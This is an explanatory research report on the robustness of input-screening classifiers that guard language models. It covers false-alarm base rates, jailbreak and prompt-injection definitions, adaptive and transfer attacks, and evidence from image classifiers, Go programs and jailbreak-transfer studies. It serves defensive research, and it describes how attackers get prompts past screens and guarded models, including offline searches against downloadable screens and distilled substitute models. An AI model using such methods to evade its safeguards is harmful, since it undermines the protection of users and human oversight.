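# How well input screening classifiers hold up against adversarial attacks

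## What an input screening classifier does, and what an attack on it must achieve

An input screening classifier is a program that checks each input to an AI model and decides whether the model may answer it. Companies that run large language models use these classifiers to block requests for help with weapons or hacking, and to catch hidden instructions that would make a model act against its user. Below, "the screen" means the classifier, and "the guarded model" means the model behind it.

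Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but that training has proved too easy to get around. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason Google DeepMind monitors inputs as well. A screen is also easy to add to an existing model because the model doesn't need retraining.

### One request, from arrival to answer

When someone sends a request to a chatbot, an input screening classifier reads it before the guarded model responds. The classifier computes a score, usually a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of an attack. If the score is above a threshold the operator has set in advance, the system blocks the request and the user sees a refusal. If the score is below the threshold, the text goes unchanged to the guarded model, which can still refuse to answer.

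Shire and Kim (2026) use this plain version as their model in *PIDS-Bench*, a test suite for screens. The screen receives a single piece of text, with no record of earlier requests and no access to the guarded model's answer. If it blocks a harmless request, the mistake is hard to correct because the request never reaches the guarded model, which might have identified it as harmless from context.

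Many working systems also put a classifier on the model's output. Some use a cascade with two thresholds, which passes inputs with low scores, blocks those with high scores, and sends the rest to a larger, more expensive model. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, a cascade that called the larger model for about 8% of inputs made fewer errors than either classifier alone, though the error bars were wide.

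### What the different kinds of screen read

The screens that need the least compute calculate a statistic of the text, usually perplexity, which measures how improbable a passage is under a language model. Some automated attacks from 2023 added strings of near-gibberish to a request, and *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) reported that a perplexity filter easily caught every one it tested. Such filters can miss fluent attacks. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) ran one over 3,000 records at five thresholds and it flagged none, although 346 of the records were successful jailbreaks. Perplexity filters can also flag harmless text, because code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, as *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns. *Broken-Token* (2025) targets scrambled text by replacing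 perplexity with a count of characters per token (tokens are the word fragments that language models process).

A second approach uses a small encoder, a neural network that turns a passage into numbers and uses them to assign a label. It does not write text. Developers take an encoder already trained on general language and fine-tune it, or train it further, on labelled examples of attacks and harmless inputs. Meta's PromptGuard has 279 million parameters and ProtectAI's detectors have 184 million, while the models they guard typically have billions.

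Larger screens are themselves language models. Early examples include Llama Guard and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned the latter on synthetic examples generated from written rules (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). An operator can also skip the fine-tuning and instruct a general-purpose model to judge each input. A screen as capable as the model it guards can double the cost of serving a request.

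Probes avoid most of that extra computation. A probe is a small classifier that reads the guarded model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while it processes the input. The simplest design multiplies the activations at each token by a set of learned weights and averages the results. The guarded model computes the activations anyway, so the system only has to add the probe's own computation. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) cites an estimate that this is roughly a millionth of what a separate language model would need. The guarded model has to process the input before the probe can score it, but the system can still stop before any answer appears. Google has put probes of this kind into its public Gemini models.

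### The threshold, and why false alarms dominate

Suppose a service receives one million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks only 0.1% of the rest. It blocks 90 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones (0.1% of 999,900), so about one in twelve blocked requests is harmful.

Catching more attacks barely raises the share of blocks that are correct. Even if the screen caught all 100 attacks, only 100 of its 1,100 blocks, about 9%, would be correct. Cutting the false block rate tenfold, to 0.01%, would raise the share to nearly half. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, likewise argued that the false alarm rate is what limits software that watches computer networks for break-ins when attacks are rare. For one prompt-injection detector, Shire and Kim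 calculated that the share of correct alarms would drop from 89% to 7% if harmless inputs rose from nine per attack to 999. Whether a thousand false alarms is too many depends on what a block leads to, since a suspended account is worse than a lost answer.

Robustness figures need to be read alongside the false-refusal rate, the share of harmless inputs that fail to get an answer. Papers on screens usually report the screen's own part of this rate, called the false-positive rate. Any operator can make a screen look robust by lowering the threshold for blocking, and a screen that blocks everything defeats every attack. Comparing the robustness of two screens therefore means little unless both wrongly refuse the same share of harmless inputs.

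*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) tested PromptGuard at its default threshold and found that it caught 22.8% of prompt injections while blocking 2.9% of harmless inputs. With the threshold raised until it blocked about 1% of harmless inputs, it caught 12.8% of injections. At 0.1%, it caught 9.4%, while the paper's own detector caught 65.3%. Summary scores can mislead. PromptGuard beats InjecGuard on the standard measure of ranking, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless input (0.874 to 0.765), but InjecGuard catches more attacks at a 1% false-positive rate (20.4% to 12.8%). On a deliberately mixed set of attacks, *From Detection to Decision* (2026) found that no method it tested caught more than 12.5% at a 1% false-positive rate.

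Comparing detectors at equal false positive rates is fair only if those rates are measured on the same kind of harmless traffic. In Shire and Kim's study, a detector that was almost perfect on ordinary test data still blocked about a third of harmless prompts that touched on security topics. The threshold also has to be chosen before the real traffic arrives. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that they set theirs on the evaluation data, which inflates their results. *PVDetector* (2026) avoids this by using 100 separate harmless queries to hold false positives to 1%, but 1% of 100 is a single query, so the limit is only approximate.

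### Three attacks that are easy to confuse

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. In the classic case, the input is an image, the alteration is too small for a person to notice, and the attacker wants only the wrong label. Much of the theory of attacks on classifiers comes from research on this case.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model give help it was trained to refuse. The user is the attacker, and the alteration doesn't have to be small or hidden, because there is no human to deceive. In prompt injection, the user is the victim. An attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or other document that the model will read while working, to try to divert it from the user's task. Jacob and colleagues point out that an injection doesn't have to ask for anything the model was trained to refuse. It can ask the model to send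 an email, which is an ordinary action but not one the user wanted.

The input to screen is naturally the user's prompt when checking for a jailbreak, but the whole document containing the instruction when checking for an injection. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) argues that tests which score the instruction alone don't measure how well a classifier detects injections.

### Passing the screen is half of an attack

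An attack on a screened language model needs an input that gets past the screen and also makes the guarded model produce the harmful behaviour. This is harder than attacking an image classifier, where the wrong label is enough. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful only if the prompt passes the input filter, the response passes the output filter if there is one, and a judge finds that the response serves the harmful goal.

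Their results show that an attack can meet one of these requirements and mostly fail the other. Against the open model Llama-2-7B, one attack method got 81% of its prompts past OpenAI's moderation filter at both input and output, but it succeeded on only 19% of harmful goals even without a filter. Another method succeeded 99% of the time against an unfiltered Mistral-7B, but the same filter caught nearly all of its prompts at the input stage. Measuring only filter evasion would therefore overrate the first method, and testing only the model would overrate the second. Neither measurement shows how often the filter and the model both fail on the same input, which this report calls joint failure.

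The two models can fail separately because they have different tasks. The screen assigns a label and the guarded model writes a response, so a change that lowers the screen's score need not make the guarded model more willing to help. Disguising a request well enough to pass the screen may also leave the guarded model unable to answer it well. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, measured this effect with two attacks that disguised both request and answer. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. They found the gap between the attacks worrying because it suggests that somebody could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

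The screen and the guarded model can still make the same mistake, even though their tasks differ. If a request comes with a convincing innocent explanation, that explanation could lead the screen to admit the request and the model to answer it.

### What the attacker knows and can reuse

A static attack is one prepared without regard to the defence it will meet, such as a prompt from a published collection. An adaptive attack is designed or searched for against the defence in place. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that only adaptive attacks test robustness convincingly, because blocking a fixed list of attacks is usually easy. Most of the catch rates above, including those from PromptShield and PIDS-Bench, come from static attacks, so they measure how a screen handles known material and are little guide to how it would handle a determined attacker.

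An attacker's options also depend on their level of access. A white-box attacker can see a model's internals and calculate how each change to the input would change its score. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe the results, which may include the score or only the final output. An attacker may have different levels of access to the screen and the model it guards. Several injection detectors are off-the-shelf components, so an attacker who downloads one has white-box access to that screen even if the guarded model is secret.

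An attacker without such access may build an attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the real target. Transfer can also happen within a single system, when an input made to defeat the guarded model also defeats the screen.

A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on most harmful questions in a domain, which makes it the most valuable attack to reuse and much more useful than a trick that extracts one answer. Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks because a dangerous project takes many steps, and a novice who can't check the answers needs reliable help with nearly all of them.

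### Architecture is only one way for two models to differ

People often call a screen "different" from the model it guards without saying whether they mean its architecture, training data, task or lineage. Architecture is the layout of the network, including its size and whether it is an encoder or a text-writing model. Training data is what the network learned from, and task is what it has to produce. Lineage is descent from a trained model, which two models can share even when their tasks differ. For example, Anthropic fine-tuned its first Constitutional Classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and used them to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the screen had a new task but a shared ancestor. A probe is tied even more closely to the guarded model because it depends directly on that model's activations.

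In the PromptShield study, four of the detectors share one base model and three share one training set, so readers can roughly separate the effects of architecture from those of training data.

| Base model | Detector (each with its own training data) | Attacks caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-base, 184M parameters | ProtectAI v2 | 2.0% |
| DeBERTa-v3-base, 184M | ProtectAI v1 | 7.1% |
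| DeBERTa-v3-base, 184M | InjecGuard | 20.4% |
| DeBERTa-v3-base, 184M | PromptShield | 43.2% |
| FLAN-T5-base, 223M | PromptShield | 70.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | PromptShield | 94.8% |

Among detectors with the same architecture, the catch rate ranges from 2% to 43% depending on who trained them and on what data. Some of that spread may arise because the team behind PromptShield also assembled the test, which could favour its own detector. With the same fine-tuning data, changing the base model raises the rate from 43% to 71% at a similar size and to 95% at a much larger one. But base models also differ in their earlier training, so this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of architecture. Catch rates also don't show whether two screens miss the same attacks, which is essential information for a defence that relies on differences between screens.

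Cunningham and colleagues found that, on static jailbreak data, probes and separately fine-tuned classifiers carried complementary signals, and that a combination could outperform either alone. The two kinds of classifier differ in their inputs as well as their architecture, so the gain can't be attributed to architecture alone.

### Two claims made for screens

Sharma and colleagues compare layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, where an attack gets through only if the holes line up. The first claim is that giving the screen a different architecture from the model it guards keeps the holes from lining up. The strongest form of this claim is that the difference in architecture protects the screen from the model's weaknesses even when the two share training data and lineage. An input that defeats one would then seldom defeat the other, even when the attacker knows about both and searches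 for an input that defeats them together.

The second claim is that a screen makes attacks harder, though some will still succeed. In its strongest form, the claim is that a screen with a false-refusal rate users will tolerate makes even the easiest reliable attack require substantially more time, money or skill, or yield substantially worse answers. This must hold against attackers who adapt to the screen. It must also hold after the first success, when the person who found a working universal jailbreak can pass it to people who could never have found it themselves.

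## Whether attacks carry over between architectures: image classifiers and Go programs

The case for building a screen differently from the model it guards has four steps:

1. Networks with different architectures learn to rely on different features of their inputs.
2. A network's weak points depend on the features it relies on, so different architectures have different weak points.
3. An attack made for one architecture will therefore usually miss another.
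4. Even an attacker who knows about both will struggle to find an input that defeats them together.

Each of these steps is plausible. Researchers have tested them on image classifiers for over a decade, much longer than chatbots have had input screening, and more recently on programs that play the board game Go. The evidence supports a weak version of the first three steps and goes against the last.

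### The early record

*Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013), the paper that made adversarial examples famous, reported that many examples made for one network also fooled others, including some with a different number of layers and some trained on different data.

In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) made adversarial examples for one kind of learning method and tried them on others, including methods very different from neural networks, such as decision trees. Many examples transferred, though the rate varied a lot from pair to pair. They also trained substitutes for classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using 800 queries to each. Examples made on the substitutes fooled the Amazon classifier 96% of the time and the Google classifier 89% of the time. Their general conclusion was limited to models that perform the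 same task, which matters for screens.

These attacks were untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counted as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that untargeted examples transferred easily between large image classifiers, but targeted examples made with the methods of the time almost never produced the chosen label on another model. When they built targeted examples against several models at once, many did transfer, though the rate still depended heavily on the attacker's method.

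### Why attacks transfer at all

A classifier divides the space of all possible images into regions, one for each label. One explanation for transfer is that two networks that have learned the same task well have boundaries in roughly the same places, so a change that pushes an image across one network's boundary will often push it across the other's. Liu and colleagues found that boundaries did line up, even though the directions in which each model's error grew fastest were almost perpendicular. This also helps explain why targeted attacks transfer less, since the "dog" region may end in the same place in both networks but border a different label in each.

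Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced transfer to the training data. They argued that photographs contain patterns that predict the label well but can be erased or reversed by a tiny change. People don't notice these patterns, but networks use them because they improve accuracy.

In the experiment behind this, the researchers altered each training image until a network gave it a wrong label, then relabelled the image with that wrong label. To a person, the photographs simply looked mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats. The researchers trained a new network on only these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It got about 63% right on a ten-category test, where guessing would get 10%. Since the visible content of the training images didn't match their labels, the new network must have learned something from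 the alterations that also helps classify ordinary photographs.

If the data contains fragile patterns, two architectures trained on it can both learn them, which partly undermines the first step of the argument. Ilyas and colleagues also found that some architectures learned more from the altered images than others, and that attacks transferred better to the ones that learned more, so architecture affects how much of the weakness a network acquires. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer and that a new network learned nothing from, so some weak points belong to a single model. But an attacker who wants transfer can search for weak points that models share.

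### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

For years nearly all of this evidence came from convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image and build up from local patterns. Vision transformers instead cut the image into patches and combine information across all the patches. If differences in architecture protect against transfer, attacks should carry over poorly between these two types of network.

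*On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) compared vision transformers (ViT), Big Transfer models (BiT) and ResNets. BiT models are convolutional networks that, like the transformers, were first trained on ImageNet-21K, a very large collection of photographs. ResNets are ordinary convolutional networks. The tests used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small pictures in 10 and 100 categories, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs. An attack could change each colour value by at most about 3% of its range on the CIFAR sets and about 6% on ImageNet.

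Against a white-box attacker, no architecture helped. Two of the six attacks reduced every model in the study to 0% accuracy.

For transfer, the researchers took 1,000 images that both models in a pair classified correctly, attacked the first model, and counted how many of the altered images the second model got wrong. They ran three attacks on each pair and reported the highest rate. Some of the results:

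| Attack made on | Tried on | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | larger ViT | 88.9% | 89.1% |
| ViT | BiT | 43.4% | 40.8% |
| ViT | ResNet | 13.9% | 44.0% |
| BiT | ViT | 10.9% | 9.8% |
| BiT | ResNet | 7.0% | 24.7% |
| ResNet | larger ResNet | 87.2% | 86.7% |
| ResNet | BiT | 22.5% | 55.3% |
| ResNet | ViT | 9.0% | 23.8% |

Attacks mostly transferred well between models of the same architecture family and poorly between families, which is consistent with the argument for different architectures. Attacks made on a transformer fooled BiT about four times as often as attacks made on BiT fooled the transformer.

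It is much less clear that architecture is the cause. BiT models and ResNets are both convolutional, yet on CIFAR-10 attacks transferred between them only 7% and 22.5% of the time, about as rarely as between convolutional networks and transformers. Training history seems to explain part of the pattern better. The transformers share their early training data with BiT but not with the CIFAR-10 ResNets, and attacks on the transformer transferred to BiT three times as often as to the ResNets. That gap disappeared on ImageNet, where the ResNets had learned from similar photographs. The larger limit on image changes there may have contributed, but it did not increase transfer from ViT to BiT.

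Image resolution can matter as much as architecture. On ImageNet, Mahmood and colleagues tested the larger transformer at two image resolutions. Attacks made on the smaller transformer fooled it 89.1% of the time at the lower resolution and 39.6% at the higher one, less often than they fooled a ResNet (44.0%).

A smaller experiment in the same paper had a similar result. The attacker had a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training data and built a substitute for a large transformer. When the substitute was a transformer without ImageNet-21K pretraining, the target still classified 92.4% of the attack images correctly. A convolutional substitute worked slightly better, lowering the target's accuracy to 84.4%, and a transformer with ImageNet-21K pretraining lowered it to 53.0%. Matching the architecture helped the attacker only when the pretraining matched too. Part of the difference probably reflects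 model quality, since a transformer trained on only a few thousand small images is a poor classifier and a poor substitute.

### A mixed ensemble as a defence

Mahmood and colleagues then used the low transfer rates to build a defence. They paired a transformer with a BiT model and had the system choose one at random for each image. Accuracy on ordinary images barely fell, averaging 98.2% on CIFAR-10 and 85.4% on ImageNet.

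The ensemble held up much better than a single model against black-box attackers. One attacker could send 10,000 queries per image and see only the resulting label. Against this attacker, the ensemble's accuracy on attacked images was higher than a single model's by 66.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 73 on CIFAR-100 and 32.1 on ImageNet. A second attacker had all the CIFAR-10 training data, could query the defence, and trained a substitute model that, like the defence, had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The ensemble still classified 57% of that attacker's images correctly, 26.2 points more than a single model.

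Choosing between the models at random may itself account for some of the robustness. An attack that searches by sending a system thousands of slightly different inputs will be misled if the outputs come from two different models. A screen in front of a language model doesn't have that advantage, because the same screen checks every input.

On ImageNet, a white-box attack on the transformer always fooled the transformer and fooled the BiT model 26.3% of the time. If the attacker targets only the transformer, an ensemble that chooses between the two models at random should be fooled 63.15% of the time on average, leaving more than a third of images safe. Mahmood and colleagues instead attacked both models at once. Their attack added up the directions that increased each model's error, with a weight for each model, and changed the image in the combined direction.

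The attack succeeded 74.0% of the time on CIFAR-10, 84.4% on CIFAR-100 and around 90% on ImageNet (the paper's text gives 91.8%, while its supplement implies 87.3%). When it weighted the two models equally on CIFAR-10, it fooled the BiT model almost every time but the transformer only 5% of the time. After the weights were tuned, it fooled each model on roughly three quarters of the images.

The separate results also give a minimum for how often one image fooled both models. On CIFAR-10, the tuned attack fooled the transformer on 72.7% of images and the BiT model on 75.3%. Those shares add up to 148%, so at least 48% of the images must have fooled both. The same arithmetic gives at least 69% on CIFAR-100 and 75% on ImageNet. Attacks aimed only at the transformer had fooled the same BiT model on about a quarter of ImageNet images. The two models had different weak points, since an attack on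 one usually missed the other, but an attacker who looked for inputs that fooled both could find many.

Mahmood and colleagues considered a stricter rule that rejects any image the models disagree on. This is closer to how a screen works, because an attack has to get past both models at once. They decided against it because it typically also rejects many harmless images, the same problem a screen has when it refuses harmless requests.

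### How much of the low transfer came from the attacks

The 2021 transfer table used three general-purpose attacks. Researchers have since designed attacks specifically to carry over from transformers. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) reports one that changes how the source transformer processes the image while the attack is being built. Examples made on a single vision transformer fooled convolutional networks 83.8% of the time, almost as often as they fooled other transformers (84.7%). Two earlier methods in the same comparison reached about 75% on the convolutional networks.

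These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2021, because the models and test conditions differ. Within the 2025 paper, with the source transformer held fixed, one component of the attack fooled convolutional networks 78.4% of the time when it acted on five chosen layers and 47.0% when it acted on all of them. A transfer rate depends on the attack as well as the pair of models, so a low rate may mean only that nobody has tuned the attack yet.

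The evidence that attacks carry over in the other direction, from convolutional networks to transformers, is weaker. *Vision Transformers* (2025) found that printed-style patches designed to fool convolutional object detectors also fooled transformer classifiers. The study didn't compare them with patches of random noise, so it's hard to know how much of the effect came from the attack rather than from covering part of the picture.

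Targeted transfer remains difficult. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) tested a method for improving it on three transformers, with target labels picked at random. Average success rose from 0.6% to 1.0% in the worst case and from 2.8% to 7.7% in the best. These are large relative gains, but an attacker who needed one particular wrong answer would still fail more than 90% of the time.

### The Go program that got a new architecture

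Invisible pixel changes may be an unusual kind of weakness, and larger, more meaningful weaknesses might depend more on architecture. Go programs provide a way to check this. In Go, two players place stones on a board and capture groups of their opponent's stones by surrounding them. The best programs are far stronger than any human.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an attacking program that beats KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, even though amateurs can beat the attacker. It leads KataGo into forming a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo responds too late to save it. The attacker won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo. One of the researchers learned to play this way and beat several other top programs.

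Those programs probably all used convolutional networks, so the architecture was an obvious possible cause of their vulnerability. KataGo's developer suggested that a convolutional network learns a local rule for whether a group of stones is safe, and that the rule fails when the group is large. A transformer, which compares distant parts of the board directly, might not have this problem.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether attacks carry over by building a Go program with a different architecture. They kept KataGo's training method but replaced its convolutional core with a 16-layer vision transformer. They trained the program from scratch on games against itself, so it shared no lineage with the vulnerable convolutional programs. It was slower to train than a convolutional version and weaker for the same amount of computation, but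 with enough search before each move it reached the level of top human players and won two of three games against professionals.

The original attacker won 2.5% of games against the transformer. The researchers then trained the attacker further against the transformer, whose network they could query but not inspect. The retrained attacker won 78% of games using a variation on the same ring, even though the transformer searched 128 times as many positions per move as in the first test.

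A study that tested only the original attacker would have reported that its success rate fell from 97% to 2.5%, and would probably have attributed the drop to the architecture. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different amounts of search. Retraining the attacker took 409 GPU-days, compared with 2,223 for training the original attacker and 563 for training the transformer itself. Attacking the new architecture therefore took extra computing, but much less than finding the weakness in the first place.

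As a control, Tseng and colleagues also trained a small convolutional program in the same way. The attacker trained against the transformer also beat this program, which suggests it wasn't exploiting a weakness specific to transformers. The transformer also lost on 13 by 13 boards and misjudged a ring that the researchers set up on an 11 by 11 board. These results make it less likely that the transformer failed only because 16 layers are too few to follow a ring across a full board, though the researchers don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

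Architecture can still greatly affect how well a fixed attack works. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks on the same million human games, one purely convolutional and one with both convolutional and transformer layers. They played both against the original attacker from 24 prepared openings that already contained a ring. The attacker won 70.4% of games against the convolutional network and 23.9% against the mixed one. This comparison isolates architecture better than most of the image studies do, but nobody retrained the attacker against the mixed network. The transformer in the other study looked even safer before the attacker was retrained against it.

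Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the likely cause of the weakness, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never meet the positions that would expose its mistake. The result from Ju and colleagues doesn't quite fit this explanation, because their convolutional network learned from human games and still lost most of the time. Perhaps the ring is too rare in either kind of game for a network to learn to handle it. Either way, the fault would lie in the training games, which changing the architecture doesn't alter.

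### What carries over to text

The most useful lesson for testing screens is that a low transfer rate shows only that attacks made for one model usually fail on another, not that inputs which defeat both are rare. In both the image ensemble and Go, an attacker who trained or optimised against the actual defence did far better than the transfer rate suggested. Attackers who adapt have also beaten text detectors. The warning about training history applies to screens too, because a screen fine-tuned from the guarded model, like Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, shares far more with that model than the image models shared with each other by having the same early training data.

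Some of the differences favour the defender. Both image classifiers in a pair perform the same task, while a screen and its guarded model don't. The attacker also needs a specific result from each of them, which is closer to a targeted attack. Transfer rates above 80% for untargeted attacks on images, where any mistake will do, therefore probably overstate how often an attack on a guarded model would also pass its screen. Pixels are also easier to optimise than words. An attacker can nudge a colour value in whichever direction increases both models' errors, but words can't be changed in such small steps, so the method that broke the image ensemble can't be applied directly to text.

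Other differences favour the attacker. A jailbreak doesn't have to be small or hidden. It is more like the ring in Go than like an altered photograph because, like the ring, it is a strategy that people can understand, vary and carry out by hand. Jailbreaks also transfer between language models, and they often exploit the meaning of a request, which any competent model has to process whatever its architecture.

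The image ensemble held up when the attacker could see neither model and failed when the attacker could see both. If a company puts a downloadable screen in front of a secret model, the attacker can see only the screen, a case Mahmood and colleagues didn't test. The attacker can work out offline how to pass the screen, then use queries to find which of the passing inputs also work on the model.

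## Why some jailbreaks work on several language models

The image studies could compare convolutional networks with transformers, but studies of chatbots mostly can't, because nearly all language models are transformers. Language models still differ in size, training data, developer and lineage, and jailbreaks transfer between some pairs far better than others. Anyone who wants a screen to differ usefully from the model it guards needs to know which of these differences affect transfer.

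### Different insides, same weaknesses

Giving a model a different internal design may not be enough to stop attacks from transferring to it. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) considers two networks that give the same output for every input but represent the input differently inside, as if one used a rotated version of the other's coordinates. Any attack on the input transfers perfectly, because the outputs match for altered inputs too. An attack that changes the internal numbers directly usually doesn't transfer, because a change that causes harm in one network has a different effect in the other.

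The size of this effect follows from the geometry. Suppose the first network's output is *w* · *φ*(*x*), where *φ*(*x*) is a list of *H* numbers representing the input and *w* is a list of weights. An attacker who can add a change of fixed size to *φ*(*x*) moves the output most by pointing the change along *w*. If the second network is a random rotation of the first, the same change moves its output cos *θ* times as much, where *θ* is the angle between *w* and its rotated version. That factor is as likely to be negative as positive, and its average size is about √(2/(π*H*)). With *H* = 4,096, the width of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average size is about 1.2%.

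Gupta and colleagues optimised numbers fed directly into one language model, bypassing its text input, and the result mostly failed on other models of the same width. But chatbot users can only send text, and text attacks that work on one model often work on others too. A different internal layout therefore offers little protection if both models respond to the same texts in similar ways.

### Which prompts does a model treat as similar?

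In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (also circulated as *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*), Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) measured how similarly two models represent prompts and compared this with how well jailbreaks transferred between them. They gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its activations at the end of each prompt, about four fifths of the way through its layers. For each prompt, they found the 100 other prompts with the closest activations. They counted two models as similar if the models mostly agreed on these neighbours.

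A toy version has four prompts, about baking bread, making soup, repairing a bicycle and repairing a car, and only one neighbour for each:

| Prompt | Nearest neighbour in model A | Nearest neighbour in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bread | Soup | Soup |
| Soup | Bread | Bread |
| Bicycle | Car | Car |
| Car | Bicycle | Bread |

The models agree on three of the five distinct links, so the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. In the real study, a score of 0.5 would mean that two models shared about 67 of the 100 neighbours of a typical prompt, while two unrelated lists would share about one. Angell and colleagues rarely saw scores above 0.5.

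The score doesn't change if one model's activations are rotated or rescaled, so it ignores differences that, by the proof above, don't affect text attacks. Using harmless prompts also keeps it from just measuring whether two models refuse the same requests.

The researchers tested 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which made 10,329 inputs, and collected ten responses to each input from every model. Another language model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave. The researchers used the average of the ten scores to measure the jailbreak's strength and the highest score to decide whether it had succeeded. For nearly one input in five, the scores included both 0 and 1, so a single attempt could easily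 have made a working jailbreak look harmless.

Angell and colleagues measured transfer by checking how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on another. Their statistic is the probability that an input that succeeded on the second model was stronger on the first than an input that failed on the second. They averaged the two directions for each pair of models, which reduced 380 ordered pairs to 190 comparisons.

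Jailbreaks never transferred weakly between highly similar models, but transfer between dissimilar models was weak for some pairs and strong for others. A high similarity score between a screen and the model it guards would therefore be a reason to worry, though a low score would be little reassurance. Jailbreaks may transfer well between dissimilar models because the models can organise ordinary prompts differently and still share whatever a particular jailbreak exploits, such as a readiness to follow instructions.

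The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which Angell and colleagues take as a sign that it strengthens with scale. I put less weight on this than they do because only six of the 20 models are that large, and three of those are versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

Strong transfer in this study means that a jailbreak's strength on one model is a good guide to its success on another, not that most jailbreaks work on both. The transfer statistic measures ranking, so it could be perfect even if only 1% of jailbreaks worked on the second model, as long as those were the strongest ones on the first.

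### Making two models more alike

Jailbreaks transfer more often between models with similar activations, but this correlation doesn't show that the similarity causes the transfer. Models from one family often share training data and safety training, and either could produce both similar activations and shared weaknesses. To test whether similarity itself matters, a researcher has to change it and measure whether transfer changes too.

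Angell and colleagues did this through distillation, which means training one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). In each of three experiments, the student and teacher came from different model families. The student trained on the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, along with 5,120 of its own refusals of harmful requests so that it would keep refusing them. The training data included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests or jailbreaks.

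Similarity rose in all three experiments. The largest increase, from 0.28 to 0.42, came when a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model imitated a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. This means that the number of shared neighbours rose from about 44 to about 59 out of 100. Jailbreaks that were strong on the student also became more successful on the teacher, both those in the fixed collection and new ones that the researchers optimised against the student.

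Training each student model to imitate the teacher's harmless answers made attacks developed on the student work better against the teacher. This evidence is causal because the researchers compared each student with itself before training, while the teacher stayed the same. Any shared origins between the models can't explain a change that appeared during the experiment.

It is less certain that the rise in similarity was the reason. Similarity jumped early in training and then levelled off, while transfer followed a different course. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because they measured similarity at only one layer. They also counted only jailbreaks that were strong on the student. If training made the student harder to jailbreak, the attacks that still worked on it might have been the best ones, which would work better on most models. Training the same student on an unrelated model's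 answers would help separate these explanations.

Either way, the result makes it riskier to rely on keeping a model secret, because an attacker can improve a substitute by asking the target only harmless questions, which an input screen isn't designed to block. It may also matter for how developers build screens. Training a screen on the outputs of the model it guards could make the two more similar in the same way, though these experiments involved only chat models.

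### Why a different brand name is weak evidence

Buying the screen from one company and the guarded model from another may not prevent the same jailbreak from working on both. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, argue that provider and architecture labels are weak guides to whether models fail independently. They rely on two 2025 studies, by Goel and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues, which found that models from different companies chose the same wrong answers more often than their individual error rates would predict.

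Tieman and Markou looked to models' writing for a better way to predict which models make the same mistakes. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them using a file-compression program, since two responses that share patterns take up less space when compressed together. To exclude similarities that came only from using the same characters equally often, they compared the results with those for scrambled versions of the same responses. They then tested whether models that wrote less alike also made fewer of the same mistakes on ten benchmarks.

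Pairs of models that wrote less alike shared fewer failures, but the relationship was weak. After adjusting for the models' ability and for similarity of meaning, the average rank correlation between difference in writing and shared failure was −0.216. On a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance, shared failure averaged 0.167 among the fifth of pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 among the fifth that wrote least alike, so even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance would predict. Sorting the pairs by similarity of meaning alone gave almost equal averages (0.141 and 0.139).

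These failures were wrong answers to exam-style questions, not responses to jailbreaks. The study is therefore better evidence against assuming that failures are independent than for any particular way of making them independent.

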